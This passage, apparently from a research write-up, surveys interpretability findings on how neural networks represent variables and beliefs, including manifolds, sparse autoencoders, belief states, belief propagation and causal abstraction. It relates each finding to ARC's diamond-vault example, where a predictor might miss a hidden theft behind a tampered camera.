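Some quantities don't fit the picture of one direction per feature. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged its activations for each correct answer. The averages for the seven days lie in order around a loop, with Sunday next to Monday. Months also form a loop, while ages and letters of the alphabet lie along open curves. A curve or surface like this is called a manifold.

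They then changed the activations to shift the model from one answer to another. When they moved along the loop, the most probable answer went from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday in order. When they moved in a straight line, as most methods do, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle of the line, unrelated words sometimes got more probability than any single answer. They found a similar correspondence for physical position in a model closer to the vault's predictor, one that predicts video of a simulated car. A diamond's location might also be a point on a curved surface in the activations, with no single direction for "on the pedestal".

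A model can have a loop in its activations without using it well. Shi and colleagues cite results from GPT-2 small, an early language model that has clean circles for days and months but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. It is also uncertain whether a loop is the basic unit, because compressing twelve correlated features, each with its own direction, into fewer dimensions produces a similar circle.

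### Which property belongs to which object

A sum of features has no order, so it can't record which property belongs to which object. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) gives the example of a duck sitting on a capybara. Adding the duck and capybara vectors gives the same result whichever animal is on top. In the vault, this could hide a theft, because a real diamond on the pedestal and a fake in the safe have the same list of features as a fake on the pedestal and the real one in the safe.

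One solution is to give each place its own transformation of the vectors. Let the matrix A stand for the pedestal and B for the safe. The network stores

r = A(real) + B(fake)

for the first situation and A(fake) + B(real) for the second. If A and B are random rotations, the transformed vectors are still nearly perpendicular, so a dot product of r with A(real) shows whether the diamond on the pedestal is real. Hinton and colleagues had proposed something similar, with a separate group of units for each role. In their scheme the roles are local and the items that fill them are distributed. The matrix version needs no separate units, because the roles can share the same space in superposition.

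Another solution uses tags. The network adds the same arbitrary vector to an object and its properties, at whatever token positions they occur, and links them by matching tags. Because the tag has no meaning of its own, someone looking for meaningful directions could find both "real" and "fake" in the activations and still not know which diamond was real.

Binding also makes features harder to count. With the matrix scheme, "real" has one direction for the pedestal and another for the safe. A method that searches for directions would list these as two unrelated features. Wattenberg and Viégas call such features echoes of each other. They don't know how common echoes are in real networks, but they point out that attention layers do something like multiplying by A and B.

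### Sparse autoencoders

The main tool for finding features nobody has named in advance is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). It is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here σ is a function such as ReLU that sets most entries of f to zero. Each entry of f is called a latent, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. Training minimizes the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ, usually with a penalty on the number or size of the active latents. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a latent and try to work out what it represents.

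If a network had one correct, or canonical, list of features, a good SAE might find it. Such a list would be unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find one in GPT-2 small, using eight dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 latents.

To test completeness, they moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 latents had a latent for the phrase "make sure", and the dictionary with 768 had nothing like it. To test whether latents can be divided, they trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German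 and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are approximate.

The sparsity penalty helps explain why latents combine features. A dictionary for three colours and three shapes could have six latents, with two active for a blue square, or nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active. The second is sparser, so a large dictionary tends towards it.

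The same thing can happen in the plane with G, T and S. A dictionary with the directions s, −g and g reconstructs all four worlds exactly, with at most one latent active in each. None of its latents represents tampering. The direction −g represents a whole world, in which the diamond is present and the camera has been tampered with. The hidden theft has the zero vector, so the dictionary reconstructs it with no active latents.

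Shi and colleagues describe a related failure called absorption. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, one latent was active on words beginning with S but not on "short", which had its own latent. By analogy, a latent for camera tampering could look reliable on most examples but be inactive on one kind of tampering. Small dictionaries have the opposite problem and tend to merge features that often occur together.

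### Different runs, different features

Dictionaries also vary between training runs on the same data. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on activations from one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if the direction of some latent in that run had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many reappeared in nearly all of them, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

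Removing unstable latents did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to superficial things such as fragments of words. A latent with a small average effect could still matter for safety. For example, a predictor might rarely need to represent a tampered camera, and removing that representation would then have little effect on averages over ordinary data.

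The individual directions changed from run to run, but they spanned largely the same space, as we would expect if each run produced different axes for that space.

Other results are more encouraging. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single run is enough to predict which latents will be stable, and that latents with many close neighbours are the most likely to be stable. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that, in a transformer trained on molecules, over 80% of a small dictionary's early-layer features reappeared almost unchanged in a larger dictionary.

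### Is there a list of variables to find?

SAEs can fail even when researchers know the underlying variables, so their failures do not show that a network has no such list of variables. In one experiment described by Shi and colleagues, the data came from two clusters in 100 dimensions, yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents got a better training score than the best dictionary with two. When a large dictionary splits a feature into many parts, the training objective may therefore be the cause, and the network may have no such parts. Absorption can happen even when the true features are perpendicular, so superposition isn't needed to explain it.

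The successes of SAEs don't show that there is such a list either, because a latent can have a clear description without being a variable the network uses. Researchers trained some SAEs whose directions could barely move from their random starting points, and language models could describe their latents almost as well as those of ordinary SAEs (scores of 0.87 and 0.90).

Leask and colleagues are uncertain whether canonical units exist. The answer depends partly on what counts as a feature, which Elhage and colleagues found hard to define. They preferred to define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably have a separate unit for. By that definition, the list of features depends on a hypothetical larger network, which the real network only approximates.

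A Bayes net's list of variables is partly a choice too. In the vault, one could replace T with a variable D that is true when exactly one of G and T is true. G and D together determine T, so a net with G, D and S can give every world the same probability as before. Anyone who saw only the probabilities could not tell which net produced them. A reporter could use either net to say whether the camera has been tampered with, but with the second it would have to work out T from G and D.

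## Do transformers carry out anything like inference in a Bayes net?

In ARC's test case, the predictor uses evidence to compute the probability of each hidden state of the vault. To see whether transformers do something similar, researchers train small ones on data from hidden processes they designed, so they can calculate the correct probabilities exactly and look for them in the activations. They have mostly found these probabilities using linear probes. But the transformers tend to track each part of a process separately, which loses information in the diamond example.

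### Belief states

Most of these experiments use a hidden Markov model (HMM), a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An HMM unrolled over time is a chain-shaped Bayes net in which each hidden state depends on the one before. An observer who knows the process but sees only its tokens can keep a belief state, the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far.

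Write the belief state as a row of probabilities, η. Each token x has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the observer's new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where 1 is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. This is the same procedure as striking out the worlds that contradict the evidence and rescaling the rest, done once per token.

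*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle started gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, it was either the fixed 1 or a random bit that happened to be 1. The fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the observer now gives 2/3 to "a random bit comes next" and 1/3 to "the fixed 0 comes next". If the next token is also a 1, it can't be the fixed 0, so it must be the random bit, and a 0 is certain to follow.

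A belief state contains more than a forecast of the next token. After a 1 and then a 0, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, as it was at the start. But the observer now knows that the next token won't be the random bit, which will help predict later tokens. A vault predictor is in a similar position if someone has tampered with a camera in a way that won't show until tomorrow.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the belief states that can occur form a fractal. They ran the network on every possible input and used linear regression to map the 64 numbers in its final residual stream to the correct belief state. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and still appeared when they fitted the map on only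 a fifth of the data. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

Another experiment used a process that emits two random bits and then a third token that indicates whether they differ. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. No single layer represented the belief states well, but the activations of all the layers together did, so a reporter that read only one layer would have missed part of the belief. Distances between the combined activations matched distances between belief states (R², the share of variance explained, was 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token forecasts (0.31).

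A transformer can predict well without representing belief states linearly. Shai and colleagues cite one with hand-picked weights that predicts the two-bit process perfectly without such a representation. So although training tends to produce linear representations, at least in small networks, it isn't guaranteed to. These experiments also didn't establish how a network computes its belief states or whether it uses them.

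### How attention approximates the update

The update rule is recursive, because each belief state depends on the one before. An attention layer instead looks at all the earlier tokens at once and adds up what it takes from each. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3 deal with this. They found that attention computes something close to

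P(state) + the sum, over all tokens so far, of [P(state | that token alone) − P(state)]

Each token adds its own correction to the starting belief, as if it were the only evidence. Older tokens count for less because the hidden state may have changed since. In one version of Mess3, a token's weight was multiplied by 0.55 with each step back, as the theory predicts. In versions where the state changes very often, the predicted factor is negative, so the effect of a token should alternate between positive and negative. Attention weights can't be negative, and networks with one attention head predicted these versions worse. Networks with two heads solved the problem by using one head for the positive corrections and the other for the negative ones.

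The sum only approximates the correct belief state. The MLP that follows transforms it to nearly match the correct belief state, although Piotrowski and colleagues don't have a full mathematical description of how. Their formula for the attention step also fits less well when tokens are very informative about the hidden state.

In the vault example, adding separate corrections gives the wrong probability. Suppose the suspicious memory reads occur in half of all episodes, with P(T) at 0.4 when they occur and 0.01 when they don't. The reads alone are no evidence about the diamond, because G and T are independent before the video arrives, so their correction to P(G) is zero. The video alone lowers P(G) from 50% to 17%. Adding the two corrections therefore gives 17% whether or not the reads occurred, but the right answer is 29% if they did and 1% if they didn't.

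Two causes can become dependent once their common effect is known, which is usually called explaining away. A sum of corrections omits this dependence, but it still contains the information the MLP needs to restore it, because the reads change the estimate of T. In a one-layer network, the MLP would have to do this part of the inference. A deeper network could also do it in later attention layers.

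### Five hidden factors

A world with many parts has too many joint states to track one by one. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested whether a transformer would track the parts separately. They combined five hidden processes, or factors. Three were versions of Mess3 with three possible outputs each, and the other two came from quantum physics and had four possible outputs each. An ideal observer needs two numbers to describe its belief about each factor.

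At each step, the five outputs together determined one token. There were 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations, and a start-of-sequence marker brought the total to 433 tokens. The network received only arbitrary token numbers, with no indication that a token such as 347 stood for five separate outputs.

A joint representation has 3⁵ = 243 coordinates, and since probabilities must sum to 1, it varies in 242 dimensions. A factored representation gives each factor its own two-dimensional subspace, so it needs only 10. It loses nothing if the matrix for every token is a product of one matrix per factor:

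T⁽ˣ⁾ = T₁⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ T₂⁽ˣ⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ T₅⁽ˣ⁾

Here ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. Under this condition, factors that start out independent stay independent given the tokens, and the observer can update its belief about each factor without using its beliefs about the others.

The main network had four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream. Before training, about 100 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in its activations. After training, 11 did, close to the 10 required for a factored representation and far below the 135 required for a joint one. Because 120 dimensions couldn't hold the full joint representation, Shai and colleagues also trained networks with 480-dimensional residual streams, which learned factored representations too.

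A linear map recovered the correct belief about all five factors. The factors' subspaces were nearly perpendicular and needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together. The network's lookup table for tokens also had this structure, with about 12 significant dimensions that sorted the 432 combinations by their hidden outputs.

The factors can affect each other. In another experiment, they formed a chain in which the outputs of earlier factors changed how later ones behaved. The tokens revealed all those outputs, so the condition still held, and the network again used about 10 dimensions.

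Shai and colleagues then broke the condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. A token that fits badly with what the observer believes about one factor is probably noise, so it is weaker evidence about the other four. Beliefs about the factors therefore become correlated, and a factored representation predicts less well than a joint one. At every noise level, the networks still came to use about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, they stayed close to 10. With 10% or more, they slowly added dimensions and predicted better, but even at 50% their representations looked more like the factored one than the joint one.

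This is good evidence that training favors separate tracking, at least at first. It is weaker evidence that the networks discard correlations, since a correlation could be stored in the last 5% of the variance and still affect predictions.

### What separate tracking loses in the vault

Suppose the video shows a diamond. The three-variable net gives P(G given S) = 2/7 and P(T given S) = 4/7. These are marginals, meaning that each is the probability of one variable with the other summed out. A predictor that stored only these two numbers would have to combine them as if G and T were independent:

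| World | Correct probability given S | Probability from the marginals |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera sound | 43% | 31% |
| Diamond present, camera tampered with | 29% | 41% |
| Diamond gone, camera tampered with | 29% | 16% |
| Diamond gone, camera sound | 0% | 12% |

The last row is impossible, because a working camera would have shown an empty pedestal. The row above it is the hidden theft that ARC cares about, and the probability computed from the marginals is little more than half its actual probability.

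No choice of matrices for the two factors could avoid this. Seeing a diamond on the video has probability 1 in three of the worlds and 0 in the world where the diamond is gone and the camera is sound. If that probability were the product of one number for the diamond's state and one for the camera's, either the number for "gone" or the number for "sound" would have to be 0. But each of those numbers also applies to a world where the video does show a diamond, and the product would wrongly be 0 there too. The probability of seeing an empty pedestal can be written as such a product, because only one world allows it.

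A reporter could still answer separate questions about the diamond and the camera correctly from the marginals, but mistakes would appear when more evidence arrives. If a technician confirms that the camera is sound, the diamond must be there. If the technician finds that someone has tampered with the camera, the chance that the diamond is gone should rise to 50%. A predictor with only the marginals would keep that chance at 29% in both cases.

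The loss is small when the predictor is confident. In the stronger version of the counterexample, where P(G) and P(T) are both 0.99, the marginals give the impossible world a probability of about 0.01%. A breaker who uses a confident predictor could therefore keep most of ARC's counterexample even if the predictor tracked the diamond and the camera separately.

Storing one more number, the probability that G and T are both true, would also remove the loss. Shai and colleagues work through a case of this size in an appendix to their 2026 paper, where representing two hidden two-state processes takes three dimensions jointly and two separately. A network could also treat the diamond and the camera as one factor with four states. Whether training would lead to either solution depends on how much it improves predictions. If tampering is rare in the training data, the noise experiments suggest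 that a network might learn the marginals early and add the dependence late or never.

### Agents that respond to each other

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this work to agents that interact. Each agent is a small random machine with a hidden memory, and each one's output is the other's next input. They proved that if an observer sees all the outputs and starts with independent beliefs about the two memories, those beliefs stay independent. They also proved that any process with two streams of tokens can be described as two agents in a loop, so being able to describe a process this way is not evidence that it contains two agents. The description saves dimensions only if the agents are simple.

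Linear probes on the final layer recovered the beliefs about both agents with an R² of at least 0.992. This is less impressive because probes on an untrained network already reached at least 0.83 in a version with the agents' roles swapped. The sequences were also only eight tokens long. But training reduced the remaining error by a factor of 40 to 280, and probes for shuffled beliefs failed throughout.

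To find out whether the networks used these beliefs, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the belief about one agent with the belief from another sequence, an operation they call belief patching. They compared the network's new forecast with what an ideal observer would predict after the same replacement. The score was

share of gap closed = 1 − KL(edited forecast ‖ target) / KL(unedited forecast ‖ target)

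A score of 100% means the edited network predicts exactly what the ideal observer would. In the main experiment, patching closed about 98% of the gap for either agent. Moving a belief only part of the way also moved the forecast part of the way, close to the correct prediction for the intermediate belief. The network had therefore learned how forecasts depend on beliefs across the whole range.

Editing along the directions that best encoded the beliefs worked, but editing along the directions that the probes read sometimes had little effect on the forecast. A reporter can thus read a belief accurately from a part of the activations that the predictor barely uses.

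Patching worked much less well when one agent was a simple two-state process in which one output marks a return to the starting state and the other leaves the observer unsure. In one arrangement, patching closed 90% of the gap for this agent and 74% for the other. With the roles swapped, it closed 69% for the two-state agent but scored −41% for its partner, meaning the edit left the forecast further from the target than no edit. An edit that avoided the directions encoding the two-state agent's belief raised the partner's score only to 14%. Ehrlich and colleagues don't know why these cases fail. Nothing in the probe results suggested they would, since beliefs overlapped just as much in other setups where patching worked well.

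Factoring also broke down when the observer could see only one agent's outputs. In one family of processes, the ideal observer's beliefs needed 8 dimensions with both agents visible and about 22 with one hidden. The trained networks went from 16 dimensions to about 27 on average. They needed more dimensions despite receiving less information because the unseen messages made their beliefs about the two agents depend on each other. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons when Ehrlich and colleagues counted the dimensions needed for 95% of the variance, but not when they used 80%.

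A real vault would resemble the version with one agent hidden. The predictor receives the camera footage and the actions, but not the thief's decisions or the state of the wiring, which can affect each other unobserved.

### Belief propagation in a transformer's weights

Belief propagation is a standard way to do inference in a network of variables without listing every state. Each variable sends each neighbour a message that scores the neighbour's possible values by how well they fit the evidence available at the sender. Each neighbour multiplies the messages it receives. Repeating this gives the exact marginals if the graph has no loops, but only an approximation if it does.

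In the vault example, after the video shows a diamond, the camera variable sends the diamond variable a weight of 1 for "present" and 0.4 for "gone", because if the diamond is gone, the video can show it only if someone has tampered with the camera. Multiplying each weight by the initial probability of 50% gives 0.5 and 0.2, and rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 29% for "gone". In log-odds, where log-odds(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)), the same update is a single addition: 0 + ln 0.4 = −0.92, which converts back to 29%.

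*Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (Coppola, 2026) gives explicit weights with which a transformer carries out belief propagation, along with a computer-checked proof. Attention heads copy the beliefs of a variable's neighbours into unused parts of the residual stream, and the MLP adds their log-odds, which is easy for a neural network. Each pass through the network performs one round of messages, and enough passes give the exact probabilities on a graph without loops.

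The construction supplies the graph as part of the input and needs the MLP to use a particular nonlinear function, the sigmoid. Coppola also argues that every transformer with this function performs a weighted form of belief propagation on some graph, whatever its weights. Since this would hold even for random weights, it gives no reason to think that the variables in the graph correspond to anything in the world, such as a diamond.

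*Neural expectation-maximization and meta-models* (2026) uses an approximation to relate ordinary attention to max-product, another version of the algorithm. Max-product looks for the most probable state of the whole world and doesn't add up the probabilities of the alternatives. In the vault example, given the video, it correctly picks the world where the diamond is present and the camera is sound, but this answer leaves out the 29% chance of a hidden theft.

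Given these constructions, if a builder wants to reject ARC's counterexample as a test case because they think transformers can't do inference in a Bayes net, they have to explain why training would never find weights like those in Coppola's construction. The construction doesn't make it likely that training would find them.

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence about training in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*. They generated sequences from a tree in which each symbol randomly produced two more, for up to four generations. The tree is a Bayes net, and belief propagation gives the exact probability of any missing symbol. They trained four-layer transformers to fill in missing symbols or to identify the symbol at the root. The networks' probabilities closely matched those of belief propagation, even on random sequences unlike their training data.

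The networks also matched belief propagation when it assumed the wrong tree. Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained some networks on data from a tree with simplified upper levels and tested them on data from the full tree. Belief propagation that assumes the simplified tree makes avoidable mistakes on the full tree's data, and the networks had the same reduced accuracy. We would have no reason to expect this from networks that predicted well by some other method. The attention patterns also resembled the tree, with nearby symbols combined in early layers and distant ones in later layers. Together these results make it likely that the networks computed something close to belief propagation, although they don't show that the networks computed every intermediate message.

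Belief propagation also suggests how a transformer could avoid the loss in the vault. The algorithm stores only one marginal per variable, but it keeps the graph and the evidence, so it can recompute the marginals when new evidence arrives. A transformer can do something similar because attention gives it access to earlier tokens. When the technician reports that the camera is sound, the network could attend to the video again and recompute what it implies. The dependence between G and T would then not need to be stored in one place. A reporter that read the activations at only one position might miss this dependence, even though the predictor could still use it.

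### Behaving as if one had a causal model

A system's behaviour alone can also imply something about what it knows. In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that an agent which makes near-optimal decisions across a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, and that the model is more accurate when the decisions are closer to optimal. A causal model is a Bayes net whose arrows also predict what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable.

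Their proof reconstructs the model from the agent's choices. In a simplified vault example, an agent has watched the video and must either raise the alarm or stay silent. It earns a point for raising the alarm if the diamond is gone, or for staying silent if the diamond is present. It then learns that, if the diamond was still there after the video, a thief has since had probability q of taking it. If the agent previously assigned probability p to the diamond being gone, its new probability is q + (1 − q)p, and raising the alarm becomes the best choice when this passes ½. An agent with the predictor's beliefs would start raising the alarm at q = 0.30, and one with the human's beliefs at about 0.495. Anyone who knows the q at which an agent's choice changes can therefore solve for p.

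This reveals the agent's probability but not how the agent stores it. The agent could have a node for G, a direction in its activations, or a procedure that computes the probability only when the agent has to decide. Even if an outsider can reconstruct a causal model from thousands of the agent's choices, a reporter may not be able to read that model from the activations with little compute.

In *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), Richens, Abel, Bellot and Everitt proved a related result for agents that can reliably achieve long sequences of goals. Again, someone can recover a model of the environment from the agent's choices, and the model becomes more accurate as the sequences get longer. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the full state of its environment, so it doesn't cover the hidden theft.

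Both theorems concern agents that perform well under many different conditions. ARC's predictor only forecasts video, and its training data may include few episodes in which tampering and theft vary independently. The predictor could forecast those data very well and still poorly model what would happen if someone deliberately disabled the camera.

### From toy processes to language models

The processes in these experiments are tiny. Those in the 2024 experiments by Shai and colleagues had three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, whereas language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. Most of the later experiments on factoring used sequences of eight tokens. More importantly, the researchers knew the hidden process in every case, but nobody knows the one behind ordinary text or video. Nobody can therefore calculate the correct belief state and check whether a large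 model has it.

Large models can't simply scale up the joint representation, because twenty yes-or-no variables have over a million joint states and a typical residual stream has only a few thousand dimensions. Tracking each variable separately takes 20 numbers, and adding a number for every pair brings the total to only 210. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, so a model that tracked thousands of variables would have to drop most of the pairwise dependences, store them in superposition, or recompute them when needed.

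Shai and colleagues (2026) argue that this puts large models under extreme pressure to factor what they learn. That seems plausible, but we can infer little from it about which dependences a model would keep.

Ehrlich and colleagues also point out that the same process can often be divided into factors in several ways, and that nobody knows which division a transformer tends to use. They suggest using sparse autoencoders to look for beliefs when the hidden process is unknown. But sparse autoencoders are designed to find features that are usually absent, and a predictor always has some degree of belief about the diamond. Shai and colleagues think this may be why some latents in large models are active on most inputs. Some of these latents may be parts of a belief, though researchers often regard them as failures of the method.

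## When is a variable really present in the activations?

As the belief-patching experiments showed, a probe can sometimes read a belief from activations that barely affect the forecast. Such a belief is present in one sense and absent in another. Researchers use at least three standards for saying that a variable such as G (the diamond is gone) is present in a network:

1. A probe can decode G from the activations.
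2. Changing the activations that supposedly encode G changes the network's behaviour as a change in G would.
3. The network's whole computation matches a graph of variables that includes G, so that changing any of them, alone or together, has the effect the graph predicts.

ARC's Bayes-net predictor meets all three by definition. A transformer might meet only the first, which even a wide layer with random weights can meet.

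### Interchange interventions

A tiny network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows how the first two standards can come apart. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and it computes whether both are 1. If the inputs are G and T (the camera has been tampered with), a positive output signals a hidden theft:

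h₁ = 0.94G − 0.34T

h₂ = 0.34G + 0.94T

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8

| World | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present, camera sound | 0 | 0 | −1.80 |
| Diamond gone, camera sound | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 |
| Diamond present, camera tampered with | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 |
| Diamond gone, camera tampered with | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 |

A probe can read G from the first unit alone, because h₁ is at least 0.60 when the diamond is gone and at most 0 when it is there. It can read T from the second unit in the same way. By the first standard, this network has one unit per variable.

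An interchange intervention tests the second standard. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, copies part of the source's activations into the base run, and lets that run finish. If the copied part encodes G, the output should be what the network would give with G's value from the source and everything else from the base.

Suppose the base is the world where the diamond is present and the camera has been tampered with, and the source is the hidden theft. Giving G its value from the source makes both statements true, so the output should be positive. But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26. The swap fails because h₂ holds some of the information about G and keeps its value from the base, where the diamond is present.

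The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the hidden layer is just the input rotated by 20 degrees. Rotating it back gives

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = G

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = T

Copying y₁ from the source and then undoing the rotation gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which produce the correct output, 0.08. The variable has its own coordinate, but that coordinate is a mixture of the two units.

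The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. With four possible bases and four possible sources, swapping y₁ gives the right answer in all 16 cases. Swapping h₁ does so in 15, for an IIA of 94%. That is weaker evidence than it looks. Only four of the 16 swaps should produce a hidden theft, and the failure is one of those four, while a network that never output a theft would still score 75%.

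Causal abstraction is the third standard in formal terms. It requires a fixed translation, τ, from states of the network to states of the algorithm. For every input x and every intervention I,

τ(network run on x with I) = algorithm run on τ(x) with τ(I)

The result must be the same whether we intervene before or after translating. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% over all possible swaps shows this for the interventions that swaps can produce. For large networks, researchers can only test a sample of the swaps.

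### Distributed alignment search

Nobody knows in advance which rotation to use in a real network. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns one:

1. Write down an algorithm that might describe the network, and pick one of its variables.
2. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, k, for the variable.
3. For many pairs of base and source inputs, use the algorithm to work out the right output after a swap.
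4. Rotate both activation vectors with a matrix R, copy the first k coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back, and let the network finish.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent until the network's outputs match the algorithm's.

If P keeps the first k coordinates of a vector and sets the rest to zero, the vector that goes back into the network is

h_new = R⁻¹[P R h_source + (1 − P) R h_base]

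Only R changes during training. The subspace R picks out then serves as a node. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied to the language model Alpaca, also learns how many dimensions the variable needs.

Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. The natural algorithm first decides whether the objects in each pair are equal, then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for these two intermediate results with an IIA of 100%. The best groups of whole neurons found by brute-force search reached 60%, and the groups of whole neurons closest to DAS's learned rotation reached 73%. In the third layer, DAS did no better than chance.

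A subspace can get a perfect score for a variable that the network has not yet computed. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word. DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word implies the second", as "dog" implies "mammal". But a second rotation split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity. The network had stored the two words' identities there but had not yet computed the relation between them. A subspace that behaves like "the camera has been tampered with" could likewise hold several clues that only a later layer combines. In the network that compared pairs, the same test failed to split the equality variable into parts for each object's identity, which is better evidence that the network had computed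 equality.

Swaps can also create activations that no input would produce. In the tiny network, copying h₁ produced the vector (0.60, 0.94), which matches none of the four worlds. A network's response to such a vector may tell us little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) discusses this problem.

### Scores on known variables

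*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. One part compares methods for locating a variable in a language model. For each task, the benchmark supplies an algorithm that might describe the model, along with fixed pairs of inputs for the swaps. It tests the methods only on inputs the model answers correctly.

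In one task, the variable is whether a two-digit addition carries a one. The base is 17 + 25, which does, and the source is 30 + 47, which doesn't, so a successful swap makes the model answer 32 instead of 42. In another, the variable is a city's continent, and a swap must change the model's answers about the continent but not its answers about the country or language. Two sets of multiple-choice questions, about colours and grade-school science, test for a variable that records the position of the right answer.

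These are the IIA percentages for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

| Method | Position (colours) | Position (science) | City's continent | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 75 (83) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 68 (80) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
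| Whole vector | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 53 (62) | 35 (45) |

"Neurons" here means the ordinary coordinates of the activation vector. DAS has an advantage because it builds its directions using the algorithm's answers, and Mueller and colleagues treat its score as a ceiling for methods that don't. The comparison between neurons and sparse-autoencoder features is fairer, because the same supervised procedure selected both. The features did no better than the neurons, and usually did worse. This is discouraging for someone who hopes to find "the diamond is gone" in a ready-made dictionary of features, although the result covers only four variables and one model.

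All the methods did badly on the carried 1. On a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, they did no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable, or may store it in a way no rotation can isolate.

The benchmark later became a public contest, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Only one team entered the part on locating variables. It submitted two methods and improved the scores significantly by using nonlinear maps instead of rotations. This could be evidence that the models store some variables nonlinearly, but a more powerful map can also raise the score without revealing anything about the model.

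### Maps of unlimited complexity

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map from activations to variables to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if it can be any reversible function. They proved that a perfect map then exists between any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
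- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. Since every input produces a distinct vector, the map can identify the input, compute the algorithm's variables from it, and write each variable to its own coordinates. A swap may then create a combination of coordinates that no input produces. The map can assign this combination to any spare vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

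The tiny network gives a complete example of this. D, the variable that could replace T in the vault's Bayes net, is true when exactly one of G and T is true. A hidden theft is "G and not D", so an algorithm could compute G and D without computing T. Suppose the network's coordinates are y₁ = G and y₂ = T, and a map exchanges the points (1, 0) and (1, 1) while leaving every other point where it is. The second coordinate then equals D in all four worlds, and swapping either coordinate gives the right output in all 16 cases. So the network perfectly implements both an algorithm that uses T and one that uses D.

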